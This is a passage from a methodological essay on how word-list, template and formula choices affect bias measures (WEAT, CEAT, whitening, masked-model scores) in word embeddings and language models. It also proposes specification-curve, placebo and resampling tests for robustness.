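Some of the strange results came from a coding error. When Husse and Spitz (2022) repeated the study in *Mind Your Bias*, they found that the original code had read ELMo's vectors for characters instead of words. After the correction, the effect size for male and female names with career and family words went from −0.38 to 1.38. The error did not affect BERT, but its effect size on the same test still went from −0.34 to 1.05. Husse and Spitz call the BERT differences slight and suggest that their cleaned-up templates and a different version of the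 model explain them. But a change of 1.39 in an effect size is large, and if the templates caused it, small edits to them can greatly change the result.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the word's vector instead of the sentence's. In BERT, this choice can reverse a result. Husse and Spitz tested how strongly the names of Black women and White men are associated with stereotypes of each group, and found an effect of −0.53 with sentence vectors and 1.49 with word vectors. Across their eight tests, the two kinds of score correlate at −0.44. Without the two tests about Black women, the correlation calculated from their results is 0.43, so the disagreement comes largely from those two. Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors because they are closer to the original WEAT and gave larger effects.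 Closeness to WEAT is the better reason, since a larger effect is not necessarily more accurate.

### Sampling natural sentences

People rarely write sentences like "This is Katie". Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, therefore used sentences from 500 million Reddit comments in their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). The procedure is:

1. For each word on the WEAT lists, collect sentences that contain it and compute the word's vector in each.
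2. Draw one of these vectors at random for every word and calculate the WEAT effect size.
3. Repeat step 2 10,000 times.
4. Combine the effect sizes $d_i$ into a weighted average.

The last step uses a random-effects model, a method for combining studies whose true effects may differ:

$$\mathrm{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}}.$$

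CES is the combined effect size, $V_i$ is the variance within draw $i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between draws. Guo and Caliskan use the variance of the words' association scores for $V_i$. Those scores are differences between cosines, so their variance is usually tiny compared with the variance between effect sizes. The weights are then almost equal, and CES is close to an unweighted average of the effect sizes.

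The standard error is more misleading because it treats each draw as a separate study. If $V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is 0.25, the standard error is 0.016 with 1,000 draws and 0.005 with 10,000. An effect of 0.02 would then have a p-value of 0.2 in the first case and less than 0.0001 in the second, although the words are the same. In the study, five results were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000, although no score changed by as much as 0.1. The p-values therefore show only that the average over these words and this collection of sentences is not exactly zero, not that other words would give the same result.

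They don't cover the choice of sentences either. Guo and Caliskan ran every test twice, once with random sentences for each model and once with the same sentences for all models. The table shows some of the largest changes, and every score in it has a p-value below $10^{-29}$.

| Test | Model | Random sentences | Same sentences for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names; career and family | BERT | 0.92 | 0.41 |
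| Science and arts; male and female | BERT | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| European- and African-American names; pleasant and unpleasant | GPT-2 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Mental and physical disease; temporary and permanent | GPT | 0.08 | −0.23 |

The effect changes sign between the two settings in eight of the 56 combinations of test and model, though never with ELMo. Guo and Caliskan still describe the variation between the settings as low. With so many draws, chance should barely change the averages, so the two sets of sentences probably differ systematically. When Husse and Spitz repeated the procedure with their own sample of Reddit comments, GPT-2's effect for career and family fell from 0.34 to 0.03.

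ELMo had the largest effects overall and GPT-2 the smallest. Guo and Caliskan connect this ranking to how much a word's vector changes with its context, which is greatest in GPT-2. But the effect size is the average difference between two sets of words divided by the standard deviation of all their scores, and drawing a random sentence for each word increases that standard deviation. If the two sets differ by 0.04 on average and the scores within each set have a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size is 1.41. If random contexts add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.04, the effect size falls to 0.82, although the average difference is the same. GPT-2's small effects may therefore partly reflect variable vectors rather than weaker stereotypes.

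A word's vector can vary with context without reflecting the gender of the person in the sentence. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model and gave it sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). In sentences with "she", the profession's vector fell on the female side of a gender direction far less reliably for stereotypically male professions than for stereotypically female ones. The study tested one model on very short sentences, but it suggests that adding a gendered pronoun to a template may not control the gender in the resulting vector.

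### One average vector per word

A third approach turns the contextual model into an ordinary table of vectors. *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) first averages the vectors of a word's fragments within a sentence, then averages the results over many sentences. Researchers can then apply any formula for static embeddings to the table.

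Averaging worked better than taking the minimum or maximum in each dimension, and much better than giving the model a single word without a sentence. The number of sentences also mattered. On one test of word similarity, the correlation between the smaller BERT's best layer and human ratings rose from 0.52 with about five sentences per word to 0.73 with about 250. Early layers did best with few sentences, and later layers caught up as the number grew.

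Bommasani and colleagues calculated 3,542 bias scores for different models, layers, formulas, social groups and target words. Scores varied widely between layers. The small and large versions of BERT showed different patterns even though they were trained on the same text. Replacing occupations with adjectives, or one list of gender words with another, changed the size of the scores but mostly preserved the pattern across layers. But the formulas gave such different results that Bommasani and colleagues call them dramatically inconsistent.

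Much of this disagreement has a geometrical explanation. For gender and occupations, the smaller RoBERTa model, a variant of BERT, appears much less biased than word2vec on a cosine version of Garg and colleagues' measure (0.008 against 0.075) but much more biased on a measure from Thomas Manzini and colleagues (0.85 against 0.24). The second measure averages the cosines between the target words and all the group words without subtracting one group from the other. If all the vectors point in similar directions, this average is high and the differences between groups are small, whatever stereotypes the model has learned. For the distance version of Garg and colleagues' measure, Bommasani and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length 1, so differences in vector length affect the scores. GPT-2 therefore scores 25.9 and word2vec 0.18. With scaling, the distance version gave much the same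 relative results as the cosine version.

### Correcting for crowded vectors

Contextual models often crowd their vectors into similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that vectors were unevenly spread over directions in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) measured an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly chosen GPT-2 vectors, compared with 0.19 for GloVe.

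A high average cosine is not in itself a problem for WEAT, which subtracts cosines and then divides by their spread. The difficulty is that a few dimensions with very large variation can dominate every cosine. Ono and colleagues correct this by whitening the vectors:

$$\vec z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\vec x-\vec\mu),$$

where $\vec\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, both estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in all directions.

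The ten original WEAT tests, run on seven models including GloVe, word2vec, BERT and GPT-2, gave 70 results. Whitening the embeddings changed more than 30% of these from significant to non-significant or the reverse, and moved effect sizes in both directions. The word lists stayed the same, so the changes come entirely from the geometry of the embeddings. Whitening also improved agreement with similarity benchmarks in the models whose vectors were most crowded together, which is a reason to prefer the corrected scores. This doesn't prove that they measure bias better, because whitening also magnifies dimensions that barely vary and may contain mostly noise. For the contextual models, each vector was an average over at most 20 sentences, which is few by the standards of Bommasani and colleagues' similarity tests.

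### Varying words and templates in masked models

Other methods use a model's predictions instead of its vectors. BERT and similar models learn to fill in hidden words, so a researcher can hide "she" in "She is an engineer" and read off the probability $p$ of "she" and of "he". The researcher then hides "engineer" too and reads off each pronoun's probability again, $p_{\text{prior}}$. Each pronoun's association score is $\log(p/p_{\text{prior}})$, which corrects for any general preference for one pronoun. The bias score is the difference between the two association scores.

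Word lists also affect bias scores in contextual models. Husse and Spitz ran this test on BERT with heavily simplified lists and with the full WEAT lists. Switching from the simplified lists to the full ones lowered the score for race and pleasantness from 0.91 to 0.43 and raised the score for gender and career from 0.54 to 1.00. The simplified lists replaced names with words such as "black" and "white", which have many uses unrelated to people.

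Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, allow for differences between words and templates in the analysis itself. They combined 94 pairs of gender words, lists of personality and character traits, and six templates in seven models from the BERT family. Two templates are indirect, such as "My father is cautious", and four include the word "personality", as in "She is known for her cautious personality". They then fitted a mixed model:

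$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{gender}+u_{\text{template}}+v_{\text{trait}}+\varepsilon.$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the bias score, and $u$ and $v$ are random effects for templates and traits. Sentences that the model scores as more natural get more weight.

The word "personality" is meant to guide the model, because a word such as "clean" more commonly describes physical cleanliness. To check their method, Shrestha and colleagues repeated an earlier test of BERT on 60 professions with the same templates. For professions that employ mostly women, the bias score went from −1.18 to −0.83, where a negative score favours women. For mostly male and balanced professions, the scores barely changed, at 1.00 and 0.41 respectively. All three scores kept the same direction, but the new analysis reduced the size of the first by about 30%. On personality and character traits, RoBERTa-large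 showed the strongest gender bias and ALBERT showed none.

The mixed model only partly allows for differences between templates. The term $u_{\text{template}}$ lets a template raise or lower the scores for both genders, but the model assumes that the gap between the genders is the same in every template. If each template is used equally often for women and men, $u$ cancels out of the comparison. A model that let the gender gap vary between templates and traits would give an error bar that better reflects the uncertainty, although six templates are very few for estimating that variation.

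### WEAT-style lists in current use

BERT and GPT-2 are now old models, but researchers still use WEAT and its word lists. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes the test in a software package for auditing language models. Users supply the word lists and the rule for extracting vectors. The worked example has five words per list, gives BERT each word on its own, and uses the sentence vector from the last layer. It is only a demonstration, but anyone who copies it will adopt two choices that did poorly in earlier comparisons.

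*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to two current text-embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. It compares 20 job postings that stress qualities such as assertiveness with 20 that stress qualities such as caring, and reports stereotypical gender associations. The study scores both the job titles and the full descriptions, which is a useful check on context. But the titles and descriptions cover the same 40 jobs, so this can't show whether other postings would give the same result.

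Researchers are also writing lists for languages and social groups that the original tests did not cover. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) extends WEAT to many languages and compares ways of extracting contextual vectors. Averaging over all layers and word fragments was the most sensitive method. Sensitivity is a risky basis for choosing a method, because the method that finds the largest effects may also exaggerate them. For India, *IndiBias* (2024) puts local names into SEAT templates, as in "Anjali is here".

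The newest Hindi lists come from *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025). The team generated 540 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of synthetic text in ten Indian languages for training language models. To check this text for bias, they train fastText vectors on it and apply WEAT, using a static embedding to help screen the training data of much newer models. They compiled the lists by hand, with 18 to 20 terms per language for each set, covering gender, caste, race, religion and region. Their description of the method mentions no comparison with alternative lists or repeated training runs. They treat scores above 1.0 as a sign of stronger stereotypes, although WEAT effect sizes don't measure strength directly. A second list written independently by Hindi speakers would be especially valuable for caste, which has no long-established WEAT list for comparison.

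## Testing whether a finding depends on its word list

A finding can pass every separate check and still fail when two choices change together. A trend might hold with new adjectives under SGNS and with the old adjectives under SVD, but not with new adjectives under SVD. A full test therefore varies the choices jointly, in an order that leaves little room for picking results afterwards:

1. Write down the claim and the result that would refute it.
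2. Collect word lists that other people built for the same concept.
3. Remove unsuitable words and lists before computing any scores.
4. Compute the result for every reasonable combination of algorithm, training run, word lists and formula.
5. Drop words one at a time, and divide each list in half.
6. Repeat the analysis with placebo lists, made of random words as common as the real ones.
7. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice.
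8. Publish every result.

### The claim and the lists

The researcher should state the finding in a form that names the words, the period and the comparison, such as "Between the 1960s and the 1990s, competence words moved towards women faster than other adjectives did". "Books became fairer to women" is too vague to test. The researcher should also set the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.002 per decade. Otherwise any positive number, however tiny, would count as evidence that the finding still holds.

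Word lists are easy to find because Antoniak and Mimno have put the sets they collected online. But many of the papers they surveyed took their lists from earlier work, most often Bolukbasi's or Caliskan's, so a researcher has to trace each list to its origin before counting it as independent.

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) is a good model for this step. It measured bias in seven pretrained embeddings with one dictionary of positive and negative words, then repeated the measurement with 16 other dictionaries to rule out an artefact of the first. Across the embeddings, positive words tended to lie closer to women and political liberals, and negative words closer to men and conservatives. According to the study, the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from WEAT can also mislead because there are so few of them. However, sentiment dictionaries share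 many words, so using 16 of them amounts to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

Someone who hasn't seen the scores should screen each word for its frequency, whether it has second meanings, and whether it belongs to a group by definition. To check for second meanings, they can read 20 random sentences for each word and period. If 16 of the 20 use the intended sense, the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so a sample this small catches only large problems.

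Small edits to a word list can matter as much as replacing it. Husse and Spitz repeated two of Guo and Caliskan's tests for stereotypes about Black women in GPT-2 and found effects of the opposite sign. They attribute the reversal to compound words, since they used "fried-chicken" where Guo and Caliskan had shortened it to "chicken".

Researchers need to check the code before attributing a result to the word list. Tan and Celis, for example, built their program on that of May and colleagues and inherited its error in reading ELMo's vectors. Studies that share code can therefore agree because of the same error.

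### Running every reasonable combination

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a method for reporting many analyses, or specifications, together. A specification is included if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another one. The last condition rules out using both the distance and the cosine versions of Garg and colleagues' score, because they are nearly the same measure.

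Two algorithms, four lists of group words, five lists of target words and two formulas give 80 specifications. Ten training runs per algorithm bring the total to 800 results, but only 20 sets of vectors need training for each corpus or decade, and the scoring takes minutes. Averaging the ten runs within each specification is best, because the differences between them are noise rather than defensible choices.

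The researcher then sorts the 80 results from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. Below the curve, a row of marks for each option shows which results used it. If one list of surnames produced all the low results, its marks bunch on the left. The results need a common scale, for example correlations or standardised slopes, because Mirzaev and colleagues found that the size of a bias score is unstable across training settings.

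Multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, is based on the same idea. Researchers list the arbitrary decisions in preparing a dataset, run the analysis for every combination of them, and show the distribution of the p-values. According to FORRT's open-science glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two methods differ mainly in their plots and in that specification curve analysis uses a joint statistical test.

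Both methods can mislead if some of the options are worse than others. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, calculate how quickly poor options shrink the share of justified analyses. If five decisions each have one justified option and one poor one, only one combination in 32, or 3%, is justified throughout. With two poor options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. The median across all combinations then describes mostly bad analyses, but the number of results makes it look authoritative.

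One of their examples applies to word lists. A study of teenagers' well-being had a 25-item questionnaire with a reliability of about 0.80, but included more than 15,000 shortened measures in its multiverse. A single item from that questionnaire has an expected reliability of about 0.14, and four items together about 0.39. Such measures give weaker results because they are noisier. For the same reason, single base pairs and lists of 20 group words shouldn't appear on the same curve as if they were equally reliable.

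Del Giudice and Gangestad distinguish choices between equivalent options, choices where one option is better, and choices where nobody knows whether one is better. Random seeds are equivalent. A list with circular words is worse than the same list without them and should be left out. The choice between SGNS and SVD, or between pronouns and family words, is usually uncertain. For uncertain choices, they recommend treating the analysis as exploratory and looking for what causes the differences in results instead of averaging over them. Controlling for word frequency changes the question, so results with and without the control belong on separate curves.

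### Why the share of significant results is not a p-value

The specifications reuse the same text and many of the same words, so a chance pattern that makes one of them significant tends to make others significant too. If 60 of 80 specifications are significant, that is therefore weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be. The share of specifications that are significant also depends on which ones the researcher included. If two of three lists give a significant result, adding three near-copies of one of those two raises the share from 67% to 83%.

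Simonsohn and colleagues solve this by shuffling the names in the data. They tested a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, and two claims from an experiment in which employers received made-up job applications under distinctively Black or other names. For each claim, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes or applicants 500 times, which removes any real link between names and outcomes, and ran all the specifications on every shuffled dataset. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a result more extreme than the real one, plus half the share with exact ties.

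| Claim | Median effect | Results with the predicted sign | Significant results with that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-named hurricanes are deadlier | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points less (p = 0.03) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.16) |

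All 90 specifications had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. If the specifications were independent, the chance of this would be about $10^{-27}$. In the last row, 14% of the specifications are significant, almost three times the 5% expected by chance, but about one in six shuffled datasets had at least as large a share.

The claim being tested determines what to shuffle in an embedding study. To test a link with the census, one can shuffle the census figures among the occupations and leave the bias scores alone. An occupation that appears on several lists has to get the same shuffled figure on each, or the specifications would seem more independent than they are. To test a difference between two sets of target words, one can shuffle the words between the sets. If the claim is that a single list leans towards men, there is nothing to shuffle among the target words,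 so the list has to be compared with placebo lists instead.

### Dropping words and dividing lists

Leave-one-out analysis removes each word in turn and recomputes the result. For an average $\bar s$ of $n$ scores, removing word $i$ changes the average by

$$\frac{\bar s-s_i}{n-1},$$

so single words matter most in short lists. A useful extension is to keep removing the most influential words until the result changes sign, and to report how many that took. The eight adjectives in the earlier bootstrap example averaged −0.010. Removing the two lowest scores, −0.06 and −0.04, brings the average to 0.003. The direction of that list thus depends on two words.

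Removing words one at a time can't detect a fault that several words share. If family words distort Garg and colleagues' gender lists, removing "mother" still leaves nine other family words for women. A test should remove related words, such as "terror", "terrorism" and "terrorist", together.

A split-half check divides the list in two and asks whether both halves give the same result. Random halves add less than one might think. Suppose the average of the whole list is $z$ standard errors from zero. When the list is divided at random, the averages of the halves lie above and below the overall average by an amount whose standard deviation is about one standard error. Both halves therefore have the same sign in a share of splits close to

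$$P(|Z|<|z|)=1-p,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $p$ the ordinary two-sided p-value. A list with $p=0.05$ passes in about 95% of random splits, and the word bootstrap has already supplied that information.

Halves that differ in a meaningful way are more informative. For the competence words, one half could come from the guide to recommendation letters and the other from the thesaurus. If only the words from the guide move towards women, the trend may reflect the language of recommendation letters. Each half has about 1.4 times the standard error of the full list, so a result that falls just short of significance in one half is not a concern.

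Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, turned the removal of words into a general score. They begin with a small random subset of a list, compute the bias, add a few words, compute it again, and continue until the list is complete. After 100 repetitions, they plot the lowest and highest bias found at each list size. The area between these two curves is the silhouette, and the list's robustness is

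$$1-\frac{\text{area of the silhouette}}{(k_{\max}-k_{\min})(b_{\max}-b_{\min})},$$

where $k$ is the number of words and $b$ the range of values that the bias measure can take. A score of 1 means that every subset gave the same bias.

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth also estimate a measure's accuracy by comparing its results on two embeddings. They treat GloVe as biased and Numberbatch, whose makers had tried to remove bias, as unbiased. Accuracy is 0.5 if the measure finds no difference between them and approaches 1 if it separates them fully.

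They tested WEAT, relative negative sentiment bias and the Embedding Coherence Test, which compares how two groups rank the same target words. Longer word lists did not always give more robust results. With GloVe and the sentiment measure, a list of 6,484 positive and negative words had a robustness of only 0.57 for religion and 0.59 for ethnicity, while a list of 290 professions reached 0.78 for gender. The Embedding Coherence Test was the most consistently robust measure but had the lowest accuracy, between 0.48 and 0.54. No measure exceeded 0.79. The measures may be at fault, or the two embeddings may differ less than their reputations suggest.

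The robustness score has two weaknesses as a test of a finding. All the subsets come from one list, so the curves must meet at that list's result, and curves from a different list could meet at a different value. The score also divides by the range of the measure. WEAT effect sizes run from −2 to 2, so a silhouette that stays between −0.1 and 0.1 has a robustness of 0.95 even though the direction of the bias is unknown. The plot is more useful than the score because it shows how many words a researcher needs before every subset falls on the same side of zero.

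### Placebo lists

A placebo list matches the real list in everything except meaning. For each competence adjective, a program could draw another adjective that is about equally common in every decade. The researcher runs the full analysis on 999 such lists and counts the number $b$ whose results are at least as extreme as the real list's. The p-value is $(b+1)/1000$.

The placebo words have to match the real list in frequency because a word's frequency alone can change its bias score. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* argues that this effect will appear with other word lists and types of bias whenever the group words differ in frequency. Frequency distorts the scores of matched placebo words in the same way, so it can't make the real list stand out from them.

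Lists of unrelated words are too easy to beat. Words on a real list resemble each other, so their scores tend to move together and their average varies more. If the scores have an average correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average of $n$ words is larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The factor is 1.9 for 28 words and a correlation of only 0.1. Placebo lists of unrelated words would vary about half as much as they should, so ordinary results would look exceptional. Antoniak and Mimno avoided this by building each artificial list from a random word and its nearest neighbours. They reasoned that any list of interest to a researcher would also be coherent.

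Nobody has published this comparison, but it would change what counts as a finding. Suppose placebo lists moved towards women by an average of 0.004 per decade, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The competence words moved by 0.0055, which differs significantly from zero but would be less than one standard deviation above the placebo average.

A researcher can also replace the group words, for example by scoring the adjectives against two lists of unrelated nouns instead of words for women and men. If the same trend appears, it isn't about gender. This test works well for surnames and family words but badly for pronouns, because English has no neutral pair of words as common as "she" and "he" and used the same way. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also used control words, and found that most differences from the controls were small, with wide variation between individual group words.

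### Where the variation comes from

When every option has been combined with every other, one can calculate how much each choice contributes. For a choice with several options,

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_o n_o(\bar y_o-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the result of specification $i$, $\bar y$ the average of all results, and $\bar y_o$ the average of the $n_o$ results that use option $o$.

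Suppose the trend per decade under SGNS is 0.006 with one word list and 0.002 with another, and under SVD it is 0.008 and 0.004. The list averages are 0.007 and 0.003, and the algorithm averages are 0.004 and 0.006. The list then accounts for 80% of the variation and the algorithm for 20%. If the lists reversed their order under SVD, some of the variation would come from the interaction between list and algorithm.

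These shares are easy to misuse. Adding one bad word list raises the share attributed to lists. A share of 80% can also describe a very small spread, so the researcher should also report the spread in the original units. In this example, the choice of list changes the size of the finding but not its direction, since all four trends are positive.

Researchers should publish the complete table of results, along with the word lists and the reasons for each exclusion. Simonsohn and colleagues also suggest registering the whole set of specifications before the analysis. Registering a single specification prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable one later, but the one chosen in advance may still be unrepresentative.

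### The break between the 1960s and 1970s

Garg and colleagues claim that the gender associations of adjectives changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other neighbouring decades, and they link this to the women's movement. They correlated the adjectives' bias scores for each pair of decades, giving a nine-by-nine table. The correlations reflect the order and spacing of the adjectives' scores, not whether adjectives as a whole moved towards women.

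They then examined how the correlations change from one column to the next. For the 1960s and 1970s, for instance, they took each of the other decades and computed the difference between its correlation with the 1960s and its correlation with the 1970s, which gives seven differences. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare these seven with the 49 differences for the other transitions. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

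The appendix repeats the test with occupations and with SVD vectors. This table shows the transition with the largest statistic in each analysis.

| Vectors | Target words | Transition | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | Adjectives | 1960s to 1970s | 0.857 | 0.00007 |
| SGNS | Occupations | 1980s to 1990s | 0.816 | 0.0002 |
| SVD | Adjectives | 1970s to 1980s | 0.878 | 0.00004 |
| SVD | Occupations | 1970s to 1980s | 0.959 | 0.000005 |

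Four analyses give three different dates, but the test detects any unusual transition, including one with unusually little change. The appendix prints the correlations for the last three analyses, so readers can calculate the average absolute change at each transition.

| Transition | SGNS, occupations | SVD, adjectives | SVD, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s to 1920s | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
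| 1920s to 1930s | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| 1930s to 1940s | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 1940s to 1950s | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 1950s to 1960s | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 1960s to 1970s | **0.064** | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 1970s to 1980s | 0.050 | **0.081** | **0.063** |
| 1980s to 1990s | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.037 |

For SGNS and occupations, the test statistic is largest for the transition with the smallest change. The largest actual change is between the 1960s and the 1970s, as it is for adjectives. Other results in the appendix have the same problem. For example, with SVD and adjectives, the step from the 1950s to the 1960s has a p-value of 0.0005, although the correlations hardly changed. Garg and colleagues also use this test for their two shifts in Asian stereotypes, so those p-values alone don't show that either shift was unusually fast.

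With this correction, the date of the largest change depends on the algorithm. For both kinds of word, it falls between the 1960s and the 1970s with SGNS and a decade later with SVD. Neither algorithm is clearly better here, so the evidence doesn't favour the peak years of the women's movement over the decade that followed.

The p-values are also far too small. The test treats the 56 differences as independent, but they come from only 36 correlations, which come from nine sets of vectors. If the 1970s vectors happen to be poor, every correlation with the 1970s falls and all seven differences move together. For comparison, if each of the eight transitions were equally likely to show the largest change by chance, a date named in advance would come first one time in eight.

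A better test would resample the adjectives, recompute the table of correlations each time, and record which transition has the largest change. Training each decade's embeddings on bootstrap samples of its documents would also include the uncertainty from the text. If the transition from the 1960s to the 1970s had the largest change in 95% of the rounds under both algorithms, the date would be secure.

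The broader claim of a change late in the century is better supported. Correlations fall as decades get further apart, so a fair comparison keeps the gap constant. For decades thirty years apart, the average correlation is lower when the later decade is the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s than when both decades lie before 1970. It falls from 0.84 to 0.75 for SGNS and occupations, from 0.94 to 0.88 for SVD and adjectives, and from 0.96 to 0.91 for SVD and occupations. The drop also lasts, whereas one bad set of vectors would have produced a dip followed by a recovery. In the SVD adjective scores, the 1910s correlate with the 1960s at 0.93, the 1970s at 0.88, the 1980s at 0.78 and the 1990s at 0.76.

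The change late in the century therefore appears with a different algorithm and with different target words, but its exact date depends on the algorithm. The test on the roughly 80 survey adjectives missing from the main list is still needed, because the alternative target words were occupations. These results also do not show that the change concerns gender. If adjectives scored against two arbitrary groups of nouns also shifted after 1970, a change in the kinds of text in the corpus would be a more likely cause than a change in how writers saw women.

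### Robust, list-dependent or undecided

A difference between two lists' results counts against a finding only if it is larger than the noise. Suppose the original list gives a trend of 0.0055 and an alternative gives 0.0010, with standard errors of 0.0018 and 0.0020. Only the original trend is significant, but the difference of 0.0045 has a 95% interval from −0.0008 to 0.0098, so the lists may well agree. If both standard errors were 0.0010, the interval would run from 0.0017 to 0.0073, and the result would depend on the list. If the lists share words or vectors, the interval needs to come from joint resampling.

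| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Robust | At least two independent lists passed the screening, and each gives an effect large enough to matter. No list gives a reliably different answer. The joint test and the placebo lists rule out chance, and no cluster of related words is responsible. |
| List-dependent | Two lists that passed the same screening give reliably different results, and with one of them the effect is reversed or too small to matter. |
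| Undecided | The intervals are too wide to tell, no independent list exists, or the lists may represent different concepts. |

"Undecided" will be the most common verdict for historical work, where texts are short and word lists are few. Researchers shouldn't report it as a failed replication. A "list-dependent" verdict can also reveal something new, for example that words for intelligence and words for diligence have different histories.

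Some researchers would prefer a fixed threshold, such as requiring 90% of specifications to agree. Setting the threshold in advance stops authors from loosening it after seeing their results, and it lets readers compare studies, but the verdict can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently re-examined one claim from each of 100 published studies. The share of claims counted as robust was 34% if every analyst had to confirm the claim, 39% if more than 80% of them had to, and 80% if more than half had to.

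If a finding must hold on every word list, even a real effect can fail, and the chance of failure grows as a researcher adds lists. Extreme bounds analysis, an older method from economics, similarly treats a relationship as robust only if it is significant in every model. With ten independent lists, a real effect twice its standard error would have the wrong sign on at least one list about a fifth of the time.

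A threshold on effect size is easier to defend than one on the share of specifications that agree. The claim being tested determines the smallest effect that matters, so adding near-copies of a list doesn't change that threshold. It can change the share, which depends on how many lists of each kind the researcher happened to find. The share is worth reporting as a description, but it shouldn't determine the conclusion.
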